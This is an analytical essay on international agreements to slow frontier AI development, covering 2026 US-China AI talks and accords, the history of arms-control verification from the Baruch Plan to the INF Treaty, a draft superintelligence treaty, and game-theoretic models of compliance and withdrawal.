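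There are serious arguments for the chip restrictions. In the race models, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, and a government that expects China to catch up during a slowdown will not permit one. The United States also accuses China of extracting capabilities from American models, so it has little reason to trust an unverified promise. But the United States could also offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for Chinese restraint, and it can't do that if it insists on keeping them whatever China does. In November, Amodei again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Under that approach, China would have to accept a limit on its pace and remain behind.

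Not everyone in China opposed talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the two presidents could make later work possible just by acknowledging that AI endangered both countries.

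### What governments agreed

Between September and November 2026, governments and companies announced four arrangements and a proposal for a fifth. The last column lists the freedom the parties gave up on paper.

| Arrangement | Parties | Freedom given up |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | United States and China | None, since neither has published a duty to report anything |
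| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September | President Trump and six American companies | Some control over internal safety checks, but none over the pace of development |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November | Six countries and ten companies | Some secrecy, where a signatory considers outside testing appropriate |
| Understanding on military AI, November | United States and China | The freedom to launch a major military operation with no human involved |
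| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Britain, as its sponsor | None so far |

#### The American–Chinese dialogue

On 24 September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted China's Commerce Ministry as saying that officials from the two countries had held a first exchange on AI during the latest round of trade negotiations. President Xi Jinping was then on a state visit to Washington. When the visit ended, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents.

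*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the Chinese text beside the American one, and the two match almost word for word. The American version promises the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese version has "in November". The American version also uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI". But Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the American term.

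Neither text limits what either country may build. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. A government could therefore conceal an accident without breaking any stated rule. The 1963 hotline did not oblige anyone to call either, but it was still worth having in a crisis. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

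It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as due. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of the presidents' agreement in Shenzhen but mentions no separate session of the dialogue.

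#### Humans in military decisions

Bessent described that agreement on military AI in a television interview on 20 November, but his wording varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the last might not. "Involved" could also describe an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without checking it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

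In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a narrower precedent in Lima by agreeing that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that China had previously resisted a public declaration. No leader is likely to want to hand the nuclear decision to a machine. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions, including some where speed could win a battle, so obeying it would require a greater sacrifice and compliance would be harder to check.

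The race continued. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent saw no conflict because he thought keeping humans involved had nothing to do with competition. That probably explains why the two presidents could agree on it.

#### The White House Accord

Trump signed the Accord with company leaders on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (webindia123, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project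 optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord became more specific in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. A dated promise by six named competitors is easier to check than anything in the American–Chinese texts, and no company has to admit auditors while the other five refuse. But a company could keep these promises and still develop AI as fast as it liked. Breaking a voluntary promise like this carries no legal penalty, although a company that missed the deadline would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

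#### Paris and Manchester

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The words "where appropriate" leave each signatory to decide when the promise applies. Because the signatories had promised so little, they had little reason to make their duties depend on the absent powers joining, and they did not do so.

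On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the two states missing from the Paris Call. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British law on AI. Companies in Britain will therefore probably not learn what new limits, if any, they face at home until those talks conclude.

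## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

A conditional promise is useful only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. A limit on the pace of AI development would be hard to check, because inspectors would have to enter laboratories and data centres that may hold other secrets. Governments faced the same problem with warships, atomic bombs and missiles, and seldom solved it.

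### The inspection trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals usually arm when both could limit their weapons, keep the same balance of power and save a great deal of money. The common explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, though a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

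An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough that states don't gain by cheating, but that doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

The first race between states A and B can illustrate a simplified version of their model. Each state gets 6 if both hold back, 5 if both race and 7 if it races alone. Suppose A inspects B, detects cheating with probability *t*, and races too if it detects any. B then expects 7 − 2*t* from cheating, so it complies only if *t* is at least 50 per cent.

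A could also break the agreement. B would respond by racing, which would normally leave A with 5, but A would now know more about B's facilities. Suppose this knowledge is worth 1.25 to A if B is completely open, and proportionately less otherwise. A then gets 5 + 1.25*t* by breaking the agreement, which is more than 6 when *t* is above 80 per cent. Any level of monitoring between 50 and 80 per cent would satisfy both states. But if B's AI laboratories shared a site with its missile command, complete openness might be worth 2.5 to A. A would then break the agreement at any level above 40 per cent, and B would cheat at any level below 50, so no agreement could work.

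More generally, let *C* be the value of keeping the agreement, *T* the value of cheating undetected, *P* the value when both race, and *E* the advantage that complete openness gives the inspector. An agreement is feasible if

(*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *P*) ≤ (*C* − *P*)/*E*.

The left side is the minimum monitoring that deters B, and the right side is the maximum that B can safely allow. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 7, the minimum would rise from 50 to 75 per cent, close to the maximum of 80.

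If inspectors learned nothing of military value, *E* would be 0 and an agreement would always be possible, however much B could gain by cheating. With complete openness, A would notice cheating immediately, so it would be no worse off than without an agreement. B doesn't need to open up at all if A can detect enough with its own satellites and spies. In the full model, A can offer B better terms for complying, but only out of what the agreement saves. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

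### Battleships and palaces

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track of them. France insisted on inspections because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weak. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If inspectors had revealed this, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

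Iraq was a more extreme case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it hoped to resume them, and it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the palaces where inspectors wanted to look for weapons were his homes. He had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Fear for his safety could explain his refusals, but senior American officials took them as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

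In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues instead that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve stability while its rivals want to upset it. That could explain why agreements are rare, but not why the same governments limited battleships but not bombers, which Coe and Vaynman explain better. Political aims seem to matter more for how long an agreement lasts, since Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s after its politics changed.

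### What the Baruch Plan asked for, and when

In 1946 the United States proposed to avoid much of the inspection problem by putting dangerous nuclear work under international ownership. The idea came from the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), often called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report proposed a global authority that would manage every part of the nuclear fuel cycle relevant to weapons and leave only peaceful uses to national governments. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech.

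Baruch's Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage all plants that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. It would license and inspect less dangerous work, and its staff would have free access. Ownership was meant to simplify inspection. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any other such plant would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended.

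The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so a government could seize the ones on its territory. Baruch estimated that the government could then build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted swift punishment for this and other violations, and insisted that no great power should be able to veto that punishment.

The plan would take effect in stages. Baruch left their details to the treaty, but his speech makes the general order clear.

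| Stage | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **Negotiation** | Enough information to explain its proposals | Nothing |
| **Treaty in force, controls being set up** | More technical information; control of its atomic plants, step by step; its veto over punishment | Control of its uranium and thorium; the right to develop a bomb; the secrecy of places open to inspectors; its veto over punishment |
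| **Controls and penalties working** | Bomb production, existing bombs and its remaining secrets about making them | Nothing more |

The United States would have given up its bombs last, and only once it accepted that the controls were adequate. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had bombs, while the Soviet Union would already have shown foreigners where its mines and laboratories were. Both countries would have lost their veto, but this would have hurt the Soviet Union more, because the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations.

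The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946).

### Why the plan failed

The United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, the plan had failed by early 1947. OSTI attributes this to both sides. The United States was demobilising while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it would not give up its bombs without adequate controls, while the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto.

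Baruch may have made agreement harder than necessary. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. But removing it would have met only one Soviet objection. The Soviet Union would still have had to stop its own bomb project and admit inspectors while the United States kept its weapons. This made the inspection trade-off especially severe, because a list of Soviet atomic sites would also have been a list of targets for the only country with atomic weapons.

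Alternatively, Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms. The Soviet Union continued its crash programme throughout the talks and tested its first bomb in 1949. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. However, the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says that most of these papers concern the last three months of 1946, when the two positions had already hardened. The papers make it plausible that Stalin would have refused any plan, but they can't show how he would have answered an offer by the United States to disarm first, because it never made one.

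The American government seriously proposed handing its atomic industry to an international body, though with conditions attached. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But support for the principle was of little use without a sequence of steps that was safe for both sides.

### Nuclear safeguards

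The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, asks for much less. Governments keep their own reactors and fuel plants, and the agency checks that nobody diverts material from them to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states without nuclear weapons have to accept these checks, known as safeguards.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) studies these arrangements as a precedent for AI. It reports that the agency monitors over 700 declared facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The agency's staff must keep commercial and industrial secrets, and face criminal penalties if they leak them.

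An outside monitor like this can ease the inspection trade-off because it can learn a great deal but tell other governments only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman think it works only if both sides trust it to report cheating and keep spies out. The CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq gave other governments a reason to doubt that monitors would keep spies out.

Cameras at declared sites can't reveal a secret site. Iraq concealed much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. The agency also uses intelligence from governments, which led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea.

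The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how much monitoring a worried government may accept. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the explosives that a nuclear weapon needs. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors at those bases could have given the United States targets for a future war, so an agreement that covered everything might have been impossible. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, including the Fordow enrichment plant, so other governments may now worry about opening even civilian sites.

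### How the INF Treaty made intrusion acceptable

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 put inspectors from each superpower on the other's territory. It eliminated a class of land-based missiles that satellites could not count reliably, because mobile launchers could move them at night.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American radar, stealth technology and factories.

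In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production facility. It had devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. The treaty allowed 13 years of inspections. Inspectors at a plant's gates could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of these vehicles, but could not enter the plant. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, and judged that risk acceptable.

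Soviet leaders also came to see inspection as less dangerous. They concluded that their generals opposed it mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the army but would hardly affect the balance of power. In the condition above, the new procedures reduced *E*, the inspector's advantage, and the leaders also came to think that *E* had been smaller than the army claimed.

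Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, complicates this explanation because he wanted better relations with the West for other reasons. But the two sides were still arguing about inspections after they had settled the other terms, so inspection was a real obstacle, even if Gorbachev's wish for an agreement helped them overcome it.

IAEA and INF inspectors could use sensors to identify uranium and missiles, which are physical objects, without learning much else. AI inspectors would lack this advantage because people can use the same chips to serve customers, design drugs, plan a war or train a more powerful model.

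### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. In November 2025 they published a complete draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They admitted that the political will for it did not yet exist.

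The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic operations, and the number of chips anyone may keep unmonitored. The unit for chips is Nvidia's H100, 16 of which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
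| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

Someone with sixteen unmonitored H100s could train a small model using 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, the limit above which training is forbidden. That limit is already strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

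#### Monitoring chips and research

Each country would have 120 days to bring its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and submit a register of them. Inspectors would then monitor the facilities continuously, using cameras, power measurements, and reruns of declared computations to check the declarations. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden uses, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Any training run in the monitored range would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors.

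A treaty that limited only chips would soon fail, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week. If the factor is ten, as a newer estimate suggests, the same drop would take two years.

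The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train. Such research is harder to monitor than chips, because a few people could do it on ordinary computers. The verification methods include interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing foreign auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers in total. These methods would help against a large secret project, but much less against a small group with a new idea.

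#### Each power's own intelligence

The United States and China would each verify compliance using satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence, and would promise not to obstruct the other's efforts. People who reported violations would have a right to protection and asylum. An international technical body would coordinate inspections, but it would have to pass everything it received to both powers.

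That rule would let each government judge the evidence for itself. But it would give up the main advantage of an outside monitor, which is that the monitor can make inspection less dangerous by telling rivals only whether a state has complied. If the technical body learned something useful about an American data centre, China would learn it too.

The draft protects some secrets. Inspectors could not take data away from a training facility, and sites important to national security could use more automated monitoring and give foreigners less access. These exceptions make the treaty easier to sign, but a military data centre is an obvious place to cheat.

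The draft allows up to 20 short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites in each country per year. These need the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council. At first, the only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion but, as Iraq showed, would not prove guilt.

#### The sovereignty it asks for

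The two powers could no longer build more capable AI, keep their large data centres closed to each other or let their scientists study whatever they like. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would also lose its technological lead. Other countries would give up more control than the two powers, because the Council could amend the treaty without their consent, and countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. A country that withdrew would also have to surrender or disable large groups of chips.

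Even so, the draft is less demanding than the Baruch Plan, because companies could still own their chips and the United States and China could veto major decisions. The order of steps is also fairer. Both countries would register their chips within the same 120 days, whereas Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to accept inspections while the United States kept its bombs.

Under the draft, inspectors could concentrate on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models did not yet do much to bring superintelligence closer. AI systems have since taken over much more of AI research. Inspectors might now have to check what people ask their models to do, which would expose far more commercial and military secrets than checking whether a model is being trained. Scher and colleagues had warned that delay would make monitoring harder for this reason.

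### Preparing the tools in advance

Before they agree on any limit, governments could start developing ways to check AI that reveal fewer secrets. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended this in a 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research. It warned that without better technology, a reliable agreement would require large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down. A plan to slow the most dangerous work could then turn into a complete pause.

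IFP describes four main techniques:

- Meters on a data centre's power supply can help distinguish training from the ordinary use of a model. An operator might fool them by making one look like the other.
- Security features built into chips can report limited facts about how somebody is using them.
- Inspectors can rerun a small random sample of computations to see whether the results match what the operator declared, much as a tax office audits only some returns.
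- A trusted AI system can examine confidential records, answer only whether the operator has broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

Each could raise the chance of detecting cheating without telling the inspector much else, as the missile sensor did. Random checks can catch cheating even when they are rare. Suppose an operator disguises a forbidden training run as 500 innocent computations, and inspectors rerun each declared computation with a 1 per cent probability. If a rerun always exposes a false declaration, the inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. But they can check only computations on chips they know about. IFP therefore also wants American intelligence agencies to learn where foreign competitors keep their computing power and how they use it.

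None of the four techniques is mature, and IFP counts barely 50 people in the world working on AI verification. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists that would give researchers chips to experiment on and build a data centre designed for verification. It also proposes a contest in which teams would make mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest seems a sensible way to find weaknesses, although IFP concedes that real intelligence services would be more capable opponents.

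IFP also suggests that the United States and China use their new AI dialogue to discuss which techniques each would accept. It acknowledges that foreign governments may distrust tools developed with the US government, but thinks speed matters more than international involvement. Leaving other countries out could take longer in the end, because China can't rely on a device it suspects of containing an American back door. Chinese engineers would probably have to help design the tools, or at least be free to take them apart.

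### Whether there is enough time

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to verify a coordinated slowdown. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) agreed with the warning but saw five obstacles, four of which Anthropic had already acknowledged.

One obstacle is time. Anthropic observed that earlier verification systems took decades to build, and that AI developers do not have that long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features in chips would take two to five years to develop. In the meantime, they propose using human inspectors and switching off any chips that nobody can monitor adequately. That would be faster, but governments have usually refused such an intrusive approach.

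Another obstacle is that the computation in a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, though the buildings that house it are harder to conceal. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s, while groups of fewer than 100 H100s might be very hard to find. Large secret programmes could therefore be easier to detect under a treaty than small ones, and each advance in efficiency would make the small ones more dangerous.

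Goldstein also points out that a pause would have to cover every advanced developer and the makers of their chips. This is more manageable than it sounds because the chip industry is so concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines needed to print them. But China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may not last.

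The fifth obstacle, which Anthropic did not mention, is China. Goldstein thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead. China's AI dialogue with the United States in September 2026 shows that its government will talk about the risks, but it has not publicly agreed to admit inspectors. Neither has the American government, possibly for similar reasons. Goldstein reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency, so the most advanced American models are now part of the government's cyber operations. A Chinese inspector checking a training run at Anthropic might therefore learn military secrets.

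## What keeps an agreement in force, and what breaks it

Even with perfect monitoring, A would only learn that B has cheated. Without a central enforcer, B has reason to comply only if it expects to lose more from A's response than it gains by cheating. That depends on how much B cares about the future and on whether A will still be able to respond.

### When repetition sustains restraint

In the first race between A and B, each gets 6 if both hold back, 5 if both race and 7 if it races alone, so in a single round both race. Now suppose they face the same choice every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races forever. Let *δ* be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. *δ* is low if the state is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

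Holding back is worth 6/(1 − *δ*) in total. Cheating brings 7 this year and 5 in every later year, a total of 7 + 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is therefore at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (7 − 6)/(7 − 5) = ½.

A state that values next year at 90 per cent of this one easily meets this condition. If it also sees a 50 per cent chance each year that a change of government will end the agreement, *δ* falls to 0.45 and the state does better by cheating now.

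The calculation assumes that the victim can always retaliate. Suppose a state that races alone has a chance *r* of gaining permanent control that year. If it succeeds, it gets 10 in every later year, whatever its rival does. If it fails, both race forever as before. The condition becomes

*δ*(2 − 5*r*) ≥ 1.

When *r* is 10 per cent, *δ* has to be at least two thirds. When *r* is 20 per cent, even a state that cares almost as much about the distant future as about today will cheat. Cheating brings it an extra 1 at the start and an average of 6 in each later year (a fifth of 10 plus four fifths of 5), which is as much as restraint would bring in those years. Above 20 per cent, patience makes cheating more attractive, because the prize lasts forever.

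*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes the extreme case as two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Meeting every day doesn't help them keep the peace, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

Whether an agreement can enforce itself therefore also depends on how decisive victory in an AI race would be. Tan assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and leave it no way to strike back, which implies a high *r*. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt this, *r* is lower and the threat of renewed racing can still deter cheating. Governments could also lower *r* by setting the limit far below the dangerous level. A cheater would then need years to reach that level, and its rivals could respond in the meantime.

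### Why a state that expects to weaken may not wait

A change in the balance of power can also break an agreement, even if nobody cheats. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100 a year. B would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but A's technology will soon reduce that to 40 per cent. A war would destroy 10 per cent of the prize, and the winner would take the rest for good.

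If B fights now, it expects 54 a year (60 per cent of 90). If it waits, A will expect 54 from fighting, so B will have to concede that much and keep 46. Even if A let B have everything until then, B would rather fight now if it were patient enough.

Both would do better if A promised B 55 a year permanently, since A would get 45, and a war now would bring it only 36. But once A is stronger, it can demand 54 for itself, and nothing obliges it to keep the old promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. B fights because it knows it will have to accept a worse peace later, even if it understands A's intentions and doesn't fear an attack.

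Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for this. If *Δ* is the fall in B's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys, a patient B fights when

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If B's chance of winning is going to fall by 20 percentage points, B fights if war would destroy less than about 17 per cent of the prize. If war would destroy half of the prize or more, no shift in power is large enough to make B fight. This may help explain why nuclear powers have not fought preventive wars against each other. However, sabotaging a rival's data centre could harm the attacker much less than a war would, unless the rival retaliated.

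Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this problem alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk war.

Powell shows that an advantage to striking first creates the same problem, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack. In each case, the danger depends on how much power shifts at once. Limiting the pace of AI development could therefore make war less likely even if it did not make the systems safer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence.

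The rising state can sometimes reduce the danger by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon points out that European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. A state with a growing lead in AI could share its technology, provided sharing didn't spread the danger.

### How treaties let their members leave

Governments know that their interests may change, so they usually agree in advance how a party can withdraw. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed these exit clauses to find a model for an agreement limiting the computing power used to train AI. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign, that some weaker states stay outside, and that no party can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, a violator would risk little more than its reputation.

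| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years at least | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made permanent | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
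| START, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | None |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | None, but Russia suspended participation |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after an initial 3 | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | None |

Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but Article X of the treaty requires three. The survey also covers the agreements to protect the ozone layer. Most of the arms treaties allow a party to withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. None of the treaties specifies when its purpose has been achieved and its limits should end altogether.

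#### When to relax a limit on AI

An AI agreement needs such conditions more than most, because a permanent limit could deprive everyone of large benefits. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a state whose view of the risk changes can still leave. Otherwise it may break the agreement instead.
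3. Verifiability: all parties can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

The order depends on Finke's assumptions that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic benefits from AI. If they feared AI less, they would care more about sovereignty, verification and precedent.

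A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the danger may be as great on that date as before. Developers who expect the limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition for ending the limit, but nobody can yet specify how much progress is enough. A council of experts could decide, though governments might not accept its judgement about which risks matter most.

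Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties can't agree on them in time, they can extend the limit for two years or let it end. The precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed on any cuts in emissions. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so Finke would impose the limit from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing it.

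This gives the parties time to learn, but it also lets a government end the limit by blocking both the new conditions and the extension. An agreement that continued until the parties replaced it would avoid that problem, although fewer governments might sign it.

#### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a party withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is meant to free the parties in time to stay ahead of an outside state that has acquired enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one developer has already completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chooses four. Roughly 70 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require longer notice.

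The figure would need to change if construction became faster or if the parties could monitor and restrict outsiders' chips. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

#### What an easy exit costs

Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the limit will prove a mistake. If it does, B would lose 10 by being unable to leave; otherwise the agreement is worth 2 to B. B therefore expects −0.4 (1.6 − 2) from an agreement with no exit and refuses to sign. The right to leave raises the expected value to 1.6, so B signs.

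A gains 2 if B stays and loses 6 if B leaves after A has fallen behind. If B would leave only in those 20 per cent of cases, A expects 0.4 and signs too. But if B would also use the easy exit for its own advantage in another 10 per cent of cases, A expects −0.4 and refuses. Requiring B to give notice can make the agreement acceptable to A again by giving A time to catch up. If notice cut A's loss from 6 to 4, A would expect a gain of 0.2.

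### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two promised reactors. That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. It tested a bomb in 2006.

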